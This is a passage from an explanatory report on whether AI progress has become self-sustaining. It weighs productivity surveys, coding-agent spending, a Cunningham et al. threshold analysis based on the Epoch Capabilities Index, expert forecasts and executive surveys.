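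- Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four in the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
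- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Use of such agents grew quickly. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes on his weblog, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of AI per day in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

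None of these figures measures the pace of discovery. Spending is an input, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress for the reasons discussed at the start. People can also misjudge their own productivity. Joel Becker and colleagues found in a 2025 study that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, although the tools have improved a lot since then.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out from such figures whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more people or training compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past data, they estimate that tripling the efficiency of AI methods adds about seven points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so tripling efficiency again takes roughly three times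 the effort. For progress to sustain itself, a seven-point gain in ability must therefore triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

The actual effect seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

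The conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on numbers nobody knows well. The paper also cites an estimate that the efficiency of AI methods grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. But if research effort is growing faster than assumed, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, the threshold rises. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

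Progress could also speed up briefly in a way that looks like the start of lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI improved one until it no longer needed any computing power, training would become twice as efficient, but further work on that process would gain nothing. Progress would slow again unless AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of training where results are easy to check, so a few months of rapid progress would be weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

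In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) said 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the measurements above. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not speed up progress, because its successors could still run short of chips, data or ideas.

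Outside the AI companies, the economy shows little sign of faster progress so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Most of the earlier period came before the strongest agents, so the survey is better evidence of slow adoption than of what AI research could achieve.
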